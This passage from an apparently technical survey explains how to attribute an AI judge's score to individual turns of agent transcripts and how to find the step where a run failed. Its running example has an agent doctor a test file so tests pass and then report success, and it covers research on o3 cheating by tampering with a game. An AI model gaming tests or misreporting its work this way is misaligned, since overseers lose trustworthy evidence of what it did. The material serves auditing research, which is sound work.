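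Features might also help with the test edit in T2, which has a share of zero. If a feature for altered tests were active at T2, the auditor would know that the model had represented the edit without lowering the score for it. Probes that locate the failing step similarly depend on hidden states containing information that is missing from the score.

Long transcripts would be much harder for these methods than the texts in the published tests. SARM, *SAFER* and *SteerRM* used single responses to prompts, P2T used mathematical solutions, and *Jacobian Scopes* used mainly short passages and translated sentences. Only *AttnTrace* used documents of more than 10,000 words, and it explained generated text instead of scores. In a model like SARM, at most 192 active features would have to represent everything that mattered in a run of perhaps a hundred turns. If two turns activated the same feature,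 the breakdown of the score would not separate their contributions. Someone would have to remove one of the turns and score the transcript again.

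## Crediting each turn with the change in expected score

Another way to divide a score is to follow it through the run and credit each turn with the change it brings. Let V_t be the value of the run after turn t, and V_0 the value before the first turn. The credit for turn t is

credit(t) = V_t − V_{t−1}

The credits for all n turns always add up to V_n − V_0, because every value except the first and last cancels. A turn that leaves the value unchanged gets zero credit, and one that lowers it gets negative credit. The method needs only n + 1 values and never removes a turn from the middle of the transcript. The credits depend on how "value" is defined, and two common definitions give very different results.

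### Two meanings of value

A prefix score is the score that a reward model or judge gives to the transcript cut off after turn t. A re-run value is the average final score when the agent continues afresh from the situation after turn t, so it estimates how the run is likely to end.

In the four-turn run, the toy judge's score is 2 for the task text and rises to 3 after the agent reads the code (T1). The score stays at 3 after the test edit (T2), rises to 8 after the passing test results (T3), and stays at 8 after the report of success (T4).

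The re-run values require an assumption about the agent. Suppose it always reads the code, and that in one run out of five it ends with evidence of success and scores 8, while in the rest it honestly reports failure and scores 3. The average from the start is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4, and it is still 4 after T1. Once the agent has edited the test file, the tests pass in every continuation, so the average is 8.

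| | Start | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Credit from prefix scores | | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Re-run value | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Credit from re-run values | | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With prefix scores, T3 gets all 5 points for evidence of success because it comes before T4. If the agent had reported success first and run the tests afterward, the report would have gotten all 5. The Shapley value splits the points evenly between the two turns. A prefix credit therefore shows when the judge's score rose, but not that the score depends on that turn, since deleting T3 alone would leave the score at 8.

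With re-run values, the hack at T2 gets all the credit. The doctored test file is still in the environment when the agent runs the tests later, so T2 determines what T3 and T4 will contain. Re-run credit measures the action's effect on the environment, so it is a form of credit assignment rather than score attribution, which gives T2 zero. A genuine repair at T2 would get the same 4 points, so someone still has to read the turn to tell whether it was a repair or a hack.

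The two sets of credits also have different totals, 6 and 4, because they start from different baselines. Prefix credits compare the transcript's score with the score of a bare task description, while re-run credits compare it with the score this agent usually achieves.

### Scores for unfinished transcripts

Prefix scores take very little compute with a scalar reward model, because one pass over the full transcript yields the score at every turn. This doesn't work if the scoring software adds a special token at the end. A judge needs a separate pass for each prefix.

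The noise that Nikulkov found in these intermediate scores is a problem for this method. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured it on pairs of short replies from a dialogue dataset. They cut both replies in each pair to the same length and checked whether reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The models did so for 57 percent of pairs at 5 tokens and 60 percent at 50 tokens, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

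Not all of this is error, because the better reply doesn't always begin better. Xie and colleagues also had strong language models, standing in for human raters, choose between the truncated replies. At 5 tokens, the language models' choices matched the order of the full replies less than 45 percent of the time, but the reward models agreed with those choices in more than 65 percent of pairs at every length. This suggests that a prefix score rates the text so far fairly well but predicts the final score poorly.

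An unfinished agent run is also odd in a way that a truncated reply isn't, because it seems to stop in the middle of the work. Suppose the toy judge deducted 2 points from any transcript without a final report. The prefix scores would be 0, 1, 1, 6 and 8, and T4 would get 2 points just for ending the run.

### Training a model to predict the outcome at every step

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced this form of the difference method in *RUDDER*, for agents that receive their reward long after the actions that earned it. They trained a separate model to predict the final reward at every step of a run, then credited each step with the change from the previous prediction. They proved that in an ideal division of the reward, each step receives exactly the change in expected reward. The expected future reward is then zero at every step, so an agent can learn how good an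 action is by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it.

They also considered integrated gradients but preferred differences, partly because two consecutive predictions share most of their errors, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared errors. Two problems remained, and both would affect agents' transcripts.

The first is what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. A late state may contain everything a model needs to predict the reward, so the model can ignore the earlier action that caused the reward. In the four-turn run, a model that had learned to rely on final reports would not change its prediction until T4, so T4 would get all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by feeding the model the changes between consecutive states.

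The other problem is that random fluctuations in the predictions become credit even when the expected reward has not changed. The researchers therefore used a type of network that carries a memory from step to step, so its predictions tend to change only when it stores something new. Such networks have trouble with very long sequences, and for video games the researchers trained theirs on stretches of 500 frames.

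The method's final average scores were higher than the standard training method's in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower in the other 23. In Bowling, it credited the moves that steered the ball toward the pins. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the way a reward is divided over a run does not change which behavior is best, as long as the parts add up to the original reward. A poor division mainly slows learning, so success in training is again weak evidence that the individual credits are right.

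Some process reward models for language models have the same target. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps up to t)

and the model learns this probability from a limited number of sampled continuations. Its input is a prefix, but its output estimates a re-run value. After training, the estimate takes one pass instead of many new runs. It reflects the agent that produced the continuations, however, and a stronger agent might recover from a position where that one usually failed.

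### Progress toward a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, value a prefix without training a predictor or running any continuations. Their agents search through documents to answer a question whose correct answer the developer already knows. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and the researchers record how probable it finds the correct answer. Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls. It is at most zero, and closer to zero when the answer is easier to predict. The remaining gap is d_k = −ℓ_k + ε, where ε is a small constant, and the value and credit are

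V_k = log(d_0 / d_k)

credit = V_{k+1} − V_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

A tool call that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. Because credit depends on the ratio, equal gains in log-probability can earn different credits. In one comparison, ℓ rose from −5.12 to −1.57 in one run and from −10.66 to −7.11 in another. Both gains are about 3.55, but the credits are 1.18 and 0.41 because the first run closed a much larger share of its gap.

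In one successful run, the agent had to find who managed a suicide-prevention program for the British rail industry. Its four tool calls got credits of +1.63, −1.03, −1.04 and +6.05, and the last call opened the page that named the person. In a failed run, the agent had already found enough to answer correctly. It then searched an incomplete page for a surname, found no match, and wrongly concluded that nobody in the group had that name. That search got −4.05. This credit is a drop in the frozen model's confidence, and Tao and colleagues infer the agent's mistake by reading the run.

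The credits improved training. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 7.2 percent before training, 30.0 percent after training with GRPO on the final outcome alone, and 35.6 percent after training with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6 percent, respectively. Averaged over four benchmarks, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger.

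Tao and colleagues trained the agents on a weighted average of each turn's credit and those of the next two turns, with later turns counting less, rather than on the simple difference. They did this because a search may return only a link, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens the page. With the smaller model, moderate look-ahead settings reached 34.7 and 35.6 percent, while the longest reached only 28.9 percent, below GRPO. These were single training runs, so small differences mean little.

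Tao and colleagues also checked the credits on 830 runs, where the sum of a run's credits correlated at 0.71 with whether its answer was correct. But the credits telescope, so their sum depends only on the first and last values. The check therefore supports the frozen model's final estimate but provides no evidence about how credit is divided among turns. Comparing individual credits with re-run values would be a better test.

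TRACE also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one particular output would measure progress when the agent has to write a software patch that spans several files. An agent would presumably get a large positive credit for opening a leaked answer key, just as it would for finding the answer through honest research.

### Running the agent again

Re-running is the only one of these methods that works with a verifier, because it changes what happens in the environment and not just the transcript. Suppose a verifier runs a clean copy of the tests and returns 1 if the bug is gone. If the agent fixes the bug in one out of ten runs from the start, but never after tampering with the tests, the re-run values are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. T2 then gets −0.1, whereas it got +4 with the judge.

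In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built an environment where an agent's run can be restarted from an earlier step. Agents handle refunds, stock and emails for a simulated online shop, and a program checks only the final state. To return to a step, the software repeats every recorded action from the beginning and confirms that each output exactly matches the original. The researchers then replace one action, let the same agent continue five times, and compare its success rate with that of five continuations after the original action.

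Without the second set of continuations, recovery that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the new action. Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, on tasks that the agents had failed repeatedly. When they repeated the agent's own action at a random step and let the agent continue, it still succeeded 27.7 percent of the time.

Their data also contain an example of a consecutive difference. In one failed run, the agent sent an incomplete email at step 43. Three of five continuations from just after step 42 succeeded, but only one of five from just after step 43 did, so the email's credit is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The negative sign makes sense, since the checker had objected to the email. But with five runs at each point, the standard error is about 0.28, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

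An auditor can also change what the agent saw instead of what it did. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and re-runs the agent from there. Its main conclusion is that a document's static usefulness does not predict its causal effect on a multi-step search. How important a turn looks may likewise be a poor guide to its effect. The paper attributes any later change in behavior to the deleted document alone, which is safe only if the agent would have behaved identically in a re-run with the document left in.

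### Effects that belong to other turns

Re-running from one turn and comparing the average with the recorded run's score is a misleading way to credit that turn, because redrawing one action also redraws all the later ones (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). In the four-turn run, redrawing T1 gives an average of 4, which is 4 points below the recorded 8. Redrawing T2 also gives an average of 4, so reading the code at T1 looks as important as the hack at T2. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which here is T2.

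Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that comparing with the recorded outcome can assign a decisive step and a useless one exactly the same effect. In a four-step toy process, the second step is a coin flip that largely determines the result, the fourth step copies it 90 percent of the time, and the other two do nothing. The comparison always gives the first two steps identical effects, −0.5 each in the worked example. Consecutive differences for the same run are 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, so the second step gets most of the credit and the first gets none.

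Consecutive differences still depend on order when two actions matter only together. Shah tested a process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total corresponds to a probability of 0.3 for each error, so the chance of failure is 0.09 at the start, 0.3 after the first error and 1 after the second. The first error therefore gets 0.21 and the second 0.70, although they were equally necessary. Shah's Shapley estimates for the two errors were 0.44 and 0.45.

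A more serious weakness for auditing is that this method assigns zero credit to cheating if the agent has learned in training to cheat reliably. Mahale points out that redrawing an action shows no effect if the agent always chooses the same one. If the agent in the four-turn run doctored the tests every time, its re-run value would be 8 from the start and every credit would be zero. The hack stands out in the table only because this agent usually fails without cheating.

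Mahale therefore recommends reading each zero alongside how often the redrawn action differed from the original. If it never differed, the turn's effect hasn't been measured. The auditor then has to force a different action, as Canale and Soulis do, and decide what the agent should have done instead.

### Resampling the actions of closed models

Re-running doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it also works on commercial models. Gerson and Aditya used it to study why these models cheat, in a two-week project for MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Their agents played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong program. A win earned the agent 10 points, and a loss or draw lost it 1. The agent could buy hints at a stated price or cheat by tampering with the game.

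The outcome was the number of runs in which the agent took a hint, divided by the number in which it either took a hint or cheated. For outcome m, task x and actions A_0, A_1 and so on, the effect of action A_i is

E[m | x, A_0, …, A_i] − E[m | x, A_0, …, A_{i−1}]

This is the same consecutive difference, but with the choice between hint and hack instead of a score. Gerson and Aditya used four runs by OpenAI's o3, two that had ended in cheating and two that had ended in a hint, and estimated each average from 20 continuations.

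In the runs that ended in cheating, the most influential action was o3's early attempt to read the opposing program's source code. The researchers had compiled the code, so o3 received only an error message, but it was still more likely to cheat afterward. In the other two runs, the most influential action was going straight to a practice game instead. In one of them, the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over those turns.

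Here the method found an influential turn that contained no cheating and gave the agent no means to cheat, but it did not explain why the turn was influential. Each continuation resamples both an action and the reasoning before it, so the cause could be the attempt itself or a thought that led to it. An average near 0.5 from 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.11, so the estimated effect of any single action is imprecise. The agreement among all four runs is stronger evidence, and Gerson and Aditya call the overall evidence moderate.

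They found no such pattern in GPT-5. In one run that ended in a hint, the share of hints rose gradually, and the most influential actions were mundane, such as reading the game's file and starting the practice game. Some decisions may have no single turning point at the level of whole turns.

### What re-running takes

Sampling 20 continuations from each point before the end of a 28-turn run means making 560 partial runs of the agent and scoring each one. Prefix scoring takes at most 29 scorings. Gerson and Aditya spent about $3,000 on their whole project, nearly all of it on calls to commercial models, and their games were much shorter and simpler than most agent tasks.

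Twenty continuations may be too few to measure small effects. In the four-turn example, final scores from the start have a standard deviation of 2 points, so T1's credit would have a standard error of about 0.63. That is small relative to a credit of 4 but large relative to a credit of 1, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Neighboring credits also share an estimate, so if chance makes the value after T2 too high, T2 gets too much credit and T3 too little by the same amount.

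An auditor can save runs by estimating the value only at intervals, such as every seventh turn, and then examining the stretch with the largest change, though this misses a rise and a fall that cancel out within one stretch. The number of runs becomes unmanageable only if every new continuation branches again. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* that trying G alternatives at each of K turns takes G^(K−1) runs, or 512 for eight alternatives and four turns. Explaining one recorded run avoids this because the new runs branch only from the recorded path.

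Restoring the environment is often a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file, which prevents repeated runs from the same point. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for the same reason. A coding agent's container is easier to restore if someone saved it at each turn or can rebuild it by repeating the commands. Websites and other outside services may have changed since the original run, and the provider may have withdrawn the model that produced it.

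Oh and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no new runs. They compare how probable an action is under the trained agent and under the version from before reinforcement learning:

advantage = β log [ π_trained(action) / π_reference(action) ]

Here β is a constant from training. If training has reached its optimum, this quantity equals the action's expected reward minus the agent's average, with an adjustment for departing from the reference model. Calculating it requires both versions of the model. The result reflects the reward used in training, so it can't explain a different judge's score. For example, if training had rewarded doctored tests, the edit at T2 would count as progress.

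## Asking a model to name the decisive turn

A judge that writes out its reasons already explains its score, and an auditor can get a more specific explanation by asking it to name the decisive turn. This requires no repeated scoring or access to the model's weights. However, the turn it names may not be the one that moved the score, and it may not be the step that made the task fail. Researchers have tested for these two errors in separate experiments.

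### Causes that the reasons leave out

To test whether a judge's reasons are faithful, a researcher can introduce a known cause and check whether the reasons mention it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The prompt gave each text a made-up label, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. The researchers then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else.

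The table shows some of the results. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text. A positive number means the judge favored the text with the 2025 date or the educated author.

| Label | Texts | Judge | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Date | Answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Date | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
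| Author's education | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Answers | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

A reason need not mention a label that made no difference, so even a faithful judge would not score 100 percent in the last column. But a shift of 30 points means GPT-4o changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. In each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the verdict GPT-4o would have given without labels. The date therefore decided at least 15 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts, and none of its reasons mentioned the date.

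The ethnicity label had the opposite result. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in almost half of its reasons, although it had hardly any effect on the verdicts. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's stated reasons to show which factors did or didn't affect its verdict.

Marioriyad and colleagues use "recency bias" to mean a preference for texts labeled with newer dates, so their result has no bearing on whether judges favor text near the end of a transcript. The experiment also used short texts, very brief reasons and models that are now old.

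A study with newer models comes closer to what an auditor does when asking a model to name a step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions, each written as numbered steps. They asked judges whether each solution contained an error and, if so, which step contained the first one. In some conditions, the prompt also included a reference answer described as correct.

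In one experiment, seven judges read 50 error-free solutions, once with the true reference answer and once with a false one. The false answer raised the share of solutions that the judges flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the 199 new flags, the judge located the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning rather than at the conclusion. Only the reference answer changed between the two conditions, so it caused the new flags. An auditor who trusted the judge's explanation would examine a sound step and overlook the false answer in the judge's prompt.

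A false answer could also hide real errors. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong conclusions and told the judges those conclusions were correct. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error when it had no reference answer. Given the false answer, judges passed the solution as error-free in 98 of those cases, compared with 2 when given the true answer. Stronger judges were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of the flawed solutions without a reference answer and 19 percent with the false one.

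A judge can reasonably rely on a reference answer if the answer is correct. But the judge presents the result as a finding about a particular step, which is a problem for an auditor. Passing tests may influence judges of agents' work in a similar way. In the four-turn run, the output in T3 seems to show that the repair worked, so a judge might find nothing wrong with the edit in T2. This is a guess, because the physics experiment did not involve agents.

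### Faults that are missing from the judge's input

A judge may also flag a faulty run without having seen the fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that always handles requests correctly. He made 300 faulty runs by changing one thing in a correct run, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Because each faulty run has a clean original, he could calculate

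Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so Δ was zero and the faults had no effect on its verdicts, whatever reasons it gave.

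When the same model read all the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. When it read all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69. The verdict therefore depends on the instructions as well as the input, and a judge may overlook a faulty turn because it was told to judge something else.

Even the step-checking judge rarely compared the reply with the record. In 50 runs, the agent's reply contained one of four invented promises or claims, such as having canceled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented statement in its explanation and accepted it. So an explanation that discusses a passage is weak evidence that the judge checked it.

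These runs have about six steps, and the planted faults were probably easier than natural ones. Mohammadi also let a language model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of those runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13.

### Omissions

Judges detect missing information less reliably than false information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 pairs of medical notes, which judges compared with consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was intact, and the other had a fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when information was added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing.

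Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission gives the model no text to examine. They therefore had one model list the facts established in the consultation and a judge look for each fact in the note. This method detected 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7 percent of intact notes, compared with 8.3 percent and 6.5 percent for the best of the eight ordinary scoring designs. It still missed most omissions, and it usually failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

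Judges of mathematical reasoning are similarly lenient. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, removed 70 percent of the steps from the middle part of correct solutions and asked three judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. The average rating was still about 3.

Mohammadi's step-checking judge, by contrast, caught every refund the agent issued without an eligibility check. Its prompt contained the written procedure, which lists that check, so the judge had something specific to look for. A developer could likewise give a coding agent's judge a list of required actions, such as reproducing the bug before editing and running an unmodified copy of the tests.

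Leave-one-out score attribution can't measure the effect of a turn that the agent never took, because there is nothing to remove. An auditor would have to write the missing turn, insert it and score the transcript again.

### The step that made the task fail

A model can correctly identify the step that made a task fail without explaining the judge's score. In Mohammadi's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its verdict hardly depended on the transcript. Yet it named the exact step with the planted fault in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

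The main benchmark for this task is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues created along with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 126 have at most 10 steps, and the other 58 are mostly longer, with 5 to 130 steps. Annotating them took three experts about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. A model is correct only if it names the same step as the annotators. Random guessing would be right 19 percent of the time on the shorter runs and 4 percent on the longer ones.

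The researchers proposed three simple ways to question a model. It can read the whole run at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining steps contains the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with direct questions of this kind. GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on the short runs, with 52 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored best on the longer ones, with 39 percent. The published percentages fit test sets of 63 short and 28 longer runs, so Opus 4.8 was only one run ahead of the next-best models on the longer runs.

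More elaborate methods help. *DeFA* first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7 percent of 184 runs, compared with 17.9 percent when the same model read each run all at once. The two methods were much closer at getting within three steps of the right answer: *DeFA* did so in 71.7 percent of runs, and the single reading in 68.5 percent. An auditor who plans to read the neighboring steps anyway would therefore gain little from the extra work on runs like these. But most of the runs have at most 10 steps, so a margin of three steps on either side covers much of the transcript.

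*DeFA* did much better on a different set of runs with planted errors, reaching 80.3 percent accuracy. Errors that agents make on their own seem harder to locate. One likely reason is what *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The later steps contain repeated attempts to recover, which look much more like failure than the click does.

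A model may notice an error without finding where it is. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions with an illogical one. Their three judges reported an error in 88 to 94 percent of the altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56 to 68 percent. The judges also reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the original, correct solutions, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck.

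### Runs with more than a hundred steps

Agents' transcripts are often far longer than most of the runs in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks such as programming, travel planning and using websites. Annotators marked the root step, the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that the agents never repaired. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps follow the root step.

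At step 73 of one run, a team of agents planning a trip recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later budget check corrected a different mistake but kept the wrong hotel total. A model has to connect the final plan to that early record and recognize that the later correction did not fix it.

The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ECHO has several model-based analysts vote on the answer. FALAT, a method by Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), follows dependencies between steps. LongRCA Bench proposes RCTA.

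| Method | Exact root step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything at once | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Read one step at a time | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Repeatedly choose a half | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% |

These results are all better than chance, since a random guess in a 156-step run would be right 0.6 percent of the time. But an auditor who read the five steps on either side of RCTA's answer would miss the root step in more than 60 percent of runs.

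RCTA first has a model summarize each segment of the run and propose suspicious steps. The software then retrieves the original text of those steps, with any earlier instructions one agent gave another. The model needs the original text because a summary may omit the detail that reveals the mistake. Finally, the model decides whether a suspicious step introduced the error or merely carried out a faulty instruction.

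Stronger models do better but still miss most root steps. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0 percent of the root steps when it read everything at once. The best combination, RCTA with Kimi K3, found 31.5 percent.

A method's success on short runs is also a poor guide to how it will do on long ones. Rafi and colleagues reported 46.0 percent for FALAT on the short runs in Who&When and 29.1 percent on the longer ones, using other models. On LongRCA Bench, FALAT finds fewer root steps than any of the simple methods. Length may not be the only reason, because the two benchmarks also contain different tasks and teams of agents. Within LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily as the runs got longer.

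### How often people agree

Part of the difficulty is that annotators often disagree about which step was decisive. For 294 of the LongRCA runs, more than one annotator submitted an answer, which gives 310 pairs of answers. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3 percent of the pairs and were within five steps of each other in 50.3 percent. In 38.1 percent, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. A gap that large is usually too wide to come from disagreement about where one action ends and the next begins, so the annotators must often have had different accounts of what went wrong.

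Agreement between two people is only a rough upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose each run has one right answer and two annotators, working independently, almost never agree on a wrong one. Agreement of 40.3 percent would then mean that each annotator is right about 63 percent of the time, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. A model could therefore exceed 40 percent, especially because experts settled disagreements before the labels became final. But a score far above 63 percent might mean the model had learned the annotators' habits. The best method's 24.1 percent is well below both figures, so unclear labels can't account for all of its errors.

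The disagreement also has little effect on which method comes first. Zhang and colleagues chose one of the available human labels at random for each of the 294 runs and repeated this 10,000 times. RCTA had the highest exact accuracy every time.

Experts have the same difficulty with much shorter texts. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step and 64 percent of the time to within one step. An auditor who wants a dependable answer should therefore ask for several candidate steps or a short range.

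### Information that the model does not report

When a model names the wrong step, it may have failed to recognize the error, or it may have recognized something about the error that did not reach its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for the second possibility in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the model's hidden state x at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

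s = w · x + b

The probe was trained on steps from runs with known errors. Training left the model unchanged and adjusted the weights w and the constant b so that s would be high for the failing step and low for the others. In a new run, the probe's answer is the step with the highest s.

The table gives the percentage of failing steps each approach found in Who&When. The prompting columns show the best of three ways of asking the model. Grafting changes the model's internal calculation.

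| Model | Short: prompting | Short: probe | Short: grafting | Longer: prompting | Longer: probe | Longer: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24 | 37 | 38 | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 21 | 44 | 33 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 | 48 | 30 | 7 | 29 | 11 |
| Llama 1B | 21 | 37 | 35 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 3B | 22 | 46 | 35 | 7 | 29 | 25 |
| Gemma 1B | 14 | 43 | 24 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
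| Gemma 4B | 11 | 44 | 22 | 7 | 21 | 18 |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model, on both short and longer runs. On the short runs, prompting did about as well as random guessing or worse, while the probe on Qwen 7B came within five points of GPT-5.6 Terra's result.

Grafting uses two groups of attention heads. Locator heads give the failing step more attention than any other step when the model is about to answer. Zheng and colleagues identified them by counting how often each head attended most to the failing step in the training runs. Writer heads contribute most to the step number the model is about to produce, whether or not it is correct. If the connection between the two groups is weak, the model may attend to the right step and still report another.

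In a new run, up to five locator heads each vote for the step they attend to most. The researchers then push each writer head's output toward the number of the winning step:

z_i ← z_i + β (‖z‖ / ‖v_i‖) v_i

Here z_i is the output of writer head i, v_i is the direction that makes the winning number more likely, and z is the combined output of all the heads in that layer. The double bars denote a vector's length, so the fraction scales the push to the size of the existing output, and β sets its strength. This needs no labels for the new run. Grafting beat the best prompt in all 14 comparisons, although its lead for Qwen 7B on the longer runs was probably a single run.

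Zheng and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call the result a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They trained the probes on labeled examples that the prompts did not include, and they used the same kind of labels to select the locator heads. The probes and heads could also exploit patterns in where errors tend to occur. A head that always attended to an early step would look like a good locator if most errors happened early. A comparison with a predictor that used only a step's position would show how much this matters, but Zheng and colleagues do not report one.

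The SOAP method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* avoids part of this problem because it learns from failed runs that aren't labeled with the step at fault. It collects the hidden states from every step of these runs and finds the main directions in which the states vary. Most steps are ordinary, so SOAP gives a high error score to a step that fits poorly with a selected group of these directions. It still uses some labeled runs to choose its settings.

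SOAP then corrects for downstream contamination by passing the scores of later steps back to the steps they depend on:

total score of step i = S_i + γ B_i

S_i is the step's own error score. B_i is the average of the later steps' scores, weighted by their attention to step i, and γ controls the size of the correction. Suppose the four turns have error scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, so the test results in T3 look most suspicious. If T3 depends on the edit in T2 with a weight of 0.8, and T4 depends on it with a weight of 0.2, then B₂ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. With γ = 1, T2's total is 1.24. Only T4 comes after T3, so B₃ is T4's score, 0.4, and T3's total is 1.1. The edit in T2 therefore ranks above the test results in T3 after the correction.

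SOAP, which uses the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B, found 47.6 percent of the failing steps in short Who&When runs and 34.5 percent in longer ones. The best of three simple ways to question the same model found 17.5 and 16.1 percent. ErrorProbe, which prompts a model to propose possible errors and then verify them, found 39.7 and 21.8 percent. ErrorProbe therefore closed most of the gap between simple questioning and SOAP on short runs, but less than a third of it on longer ones.

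The two studies make it likely that some of the failure comes from reporting. Much of it must have other causes, since even the best probe missed about half of the failing steps in short runs and 71 percent in longer ones. Both studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters and runs much shorter than those in LongRCA Bench. The gap may be smaller in leading models, which already answer direct questions much better.

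The information that a probe finds, like an active feature, may not have affected the judge's score. An auditor could test this by adapting grafting to a judge, strengthening the internal signal for the suspected step and checking whether the score changes. Zheng and colleagues changed only the step number that the model reported.

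## Why attributions become unstable in long transcripts

An auditor who runs the same attribution twice on a long transcript may get two different lists of important turns. This happens mainly because the same score is divided among more turns in a longer transcript, so the typical share shrinks while the error in measuring each share stays about the same.

### Measuring stability

An attribution is stable if repeating it on the same transcript, or on a copy with a trivial change such as a reworded sentence, ranks the turns in the same way. Rank correlation compares two complete rankings:

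ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a turn's two ranks and n is the number of turns. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Every turn counts equally, which can mislead when the transcript is long. Suppose two runs of a method agree on the top five of 200 turns and order the other 195 at random. The rank correlation averages only about 0.07, although an auditor who reads five turns would read the same five both times.

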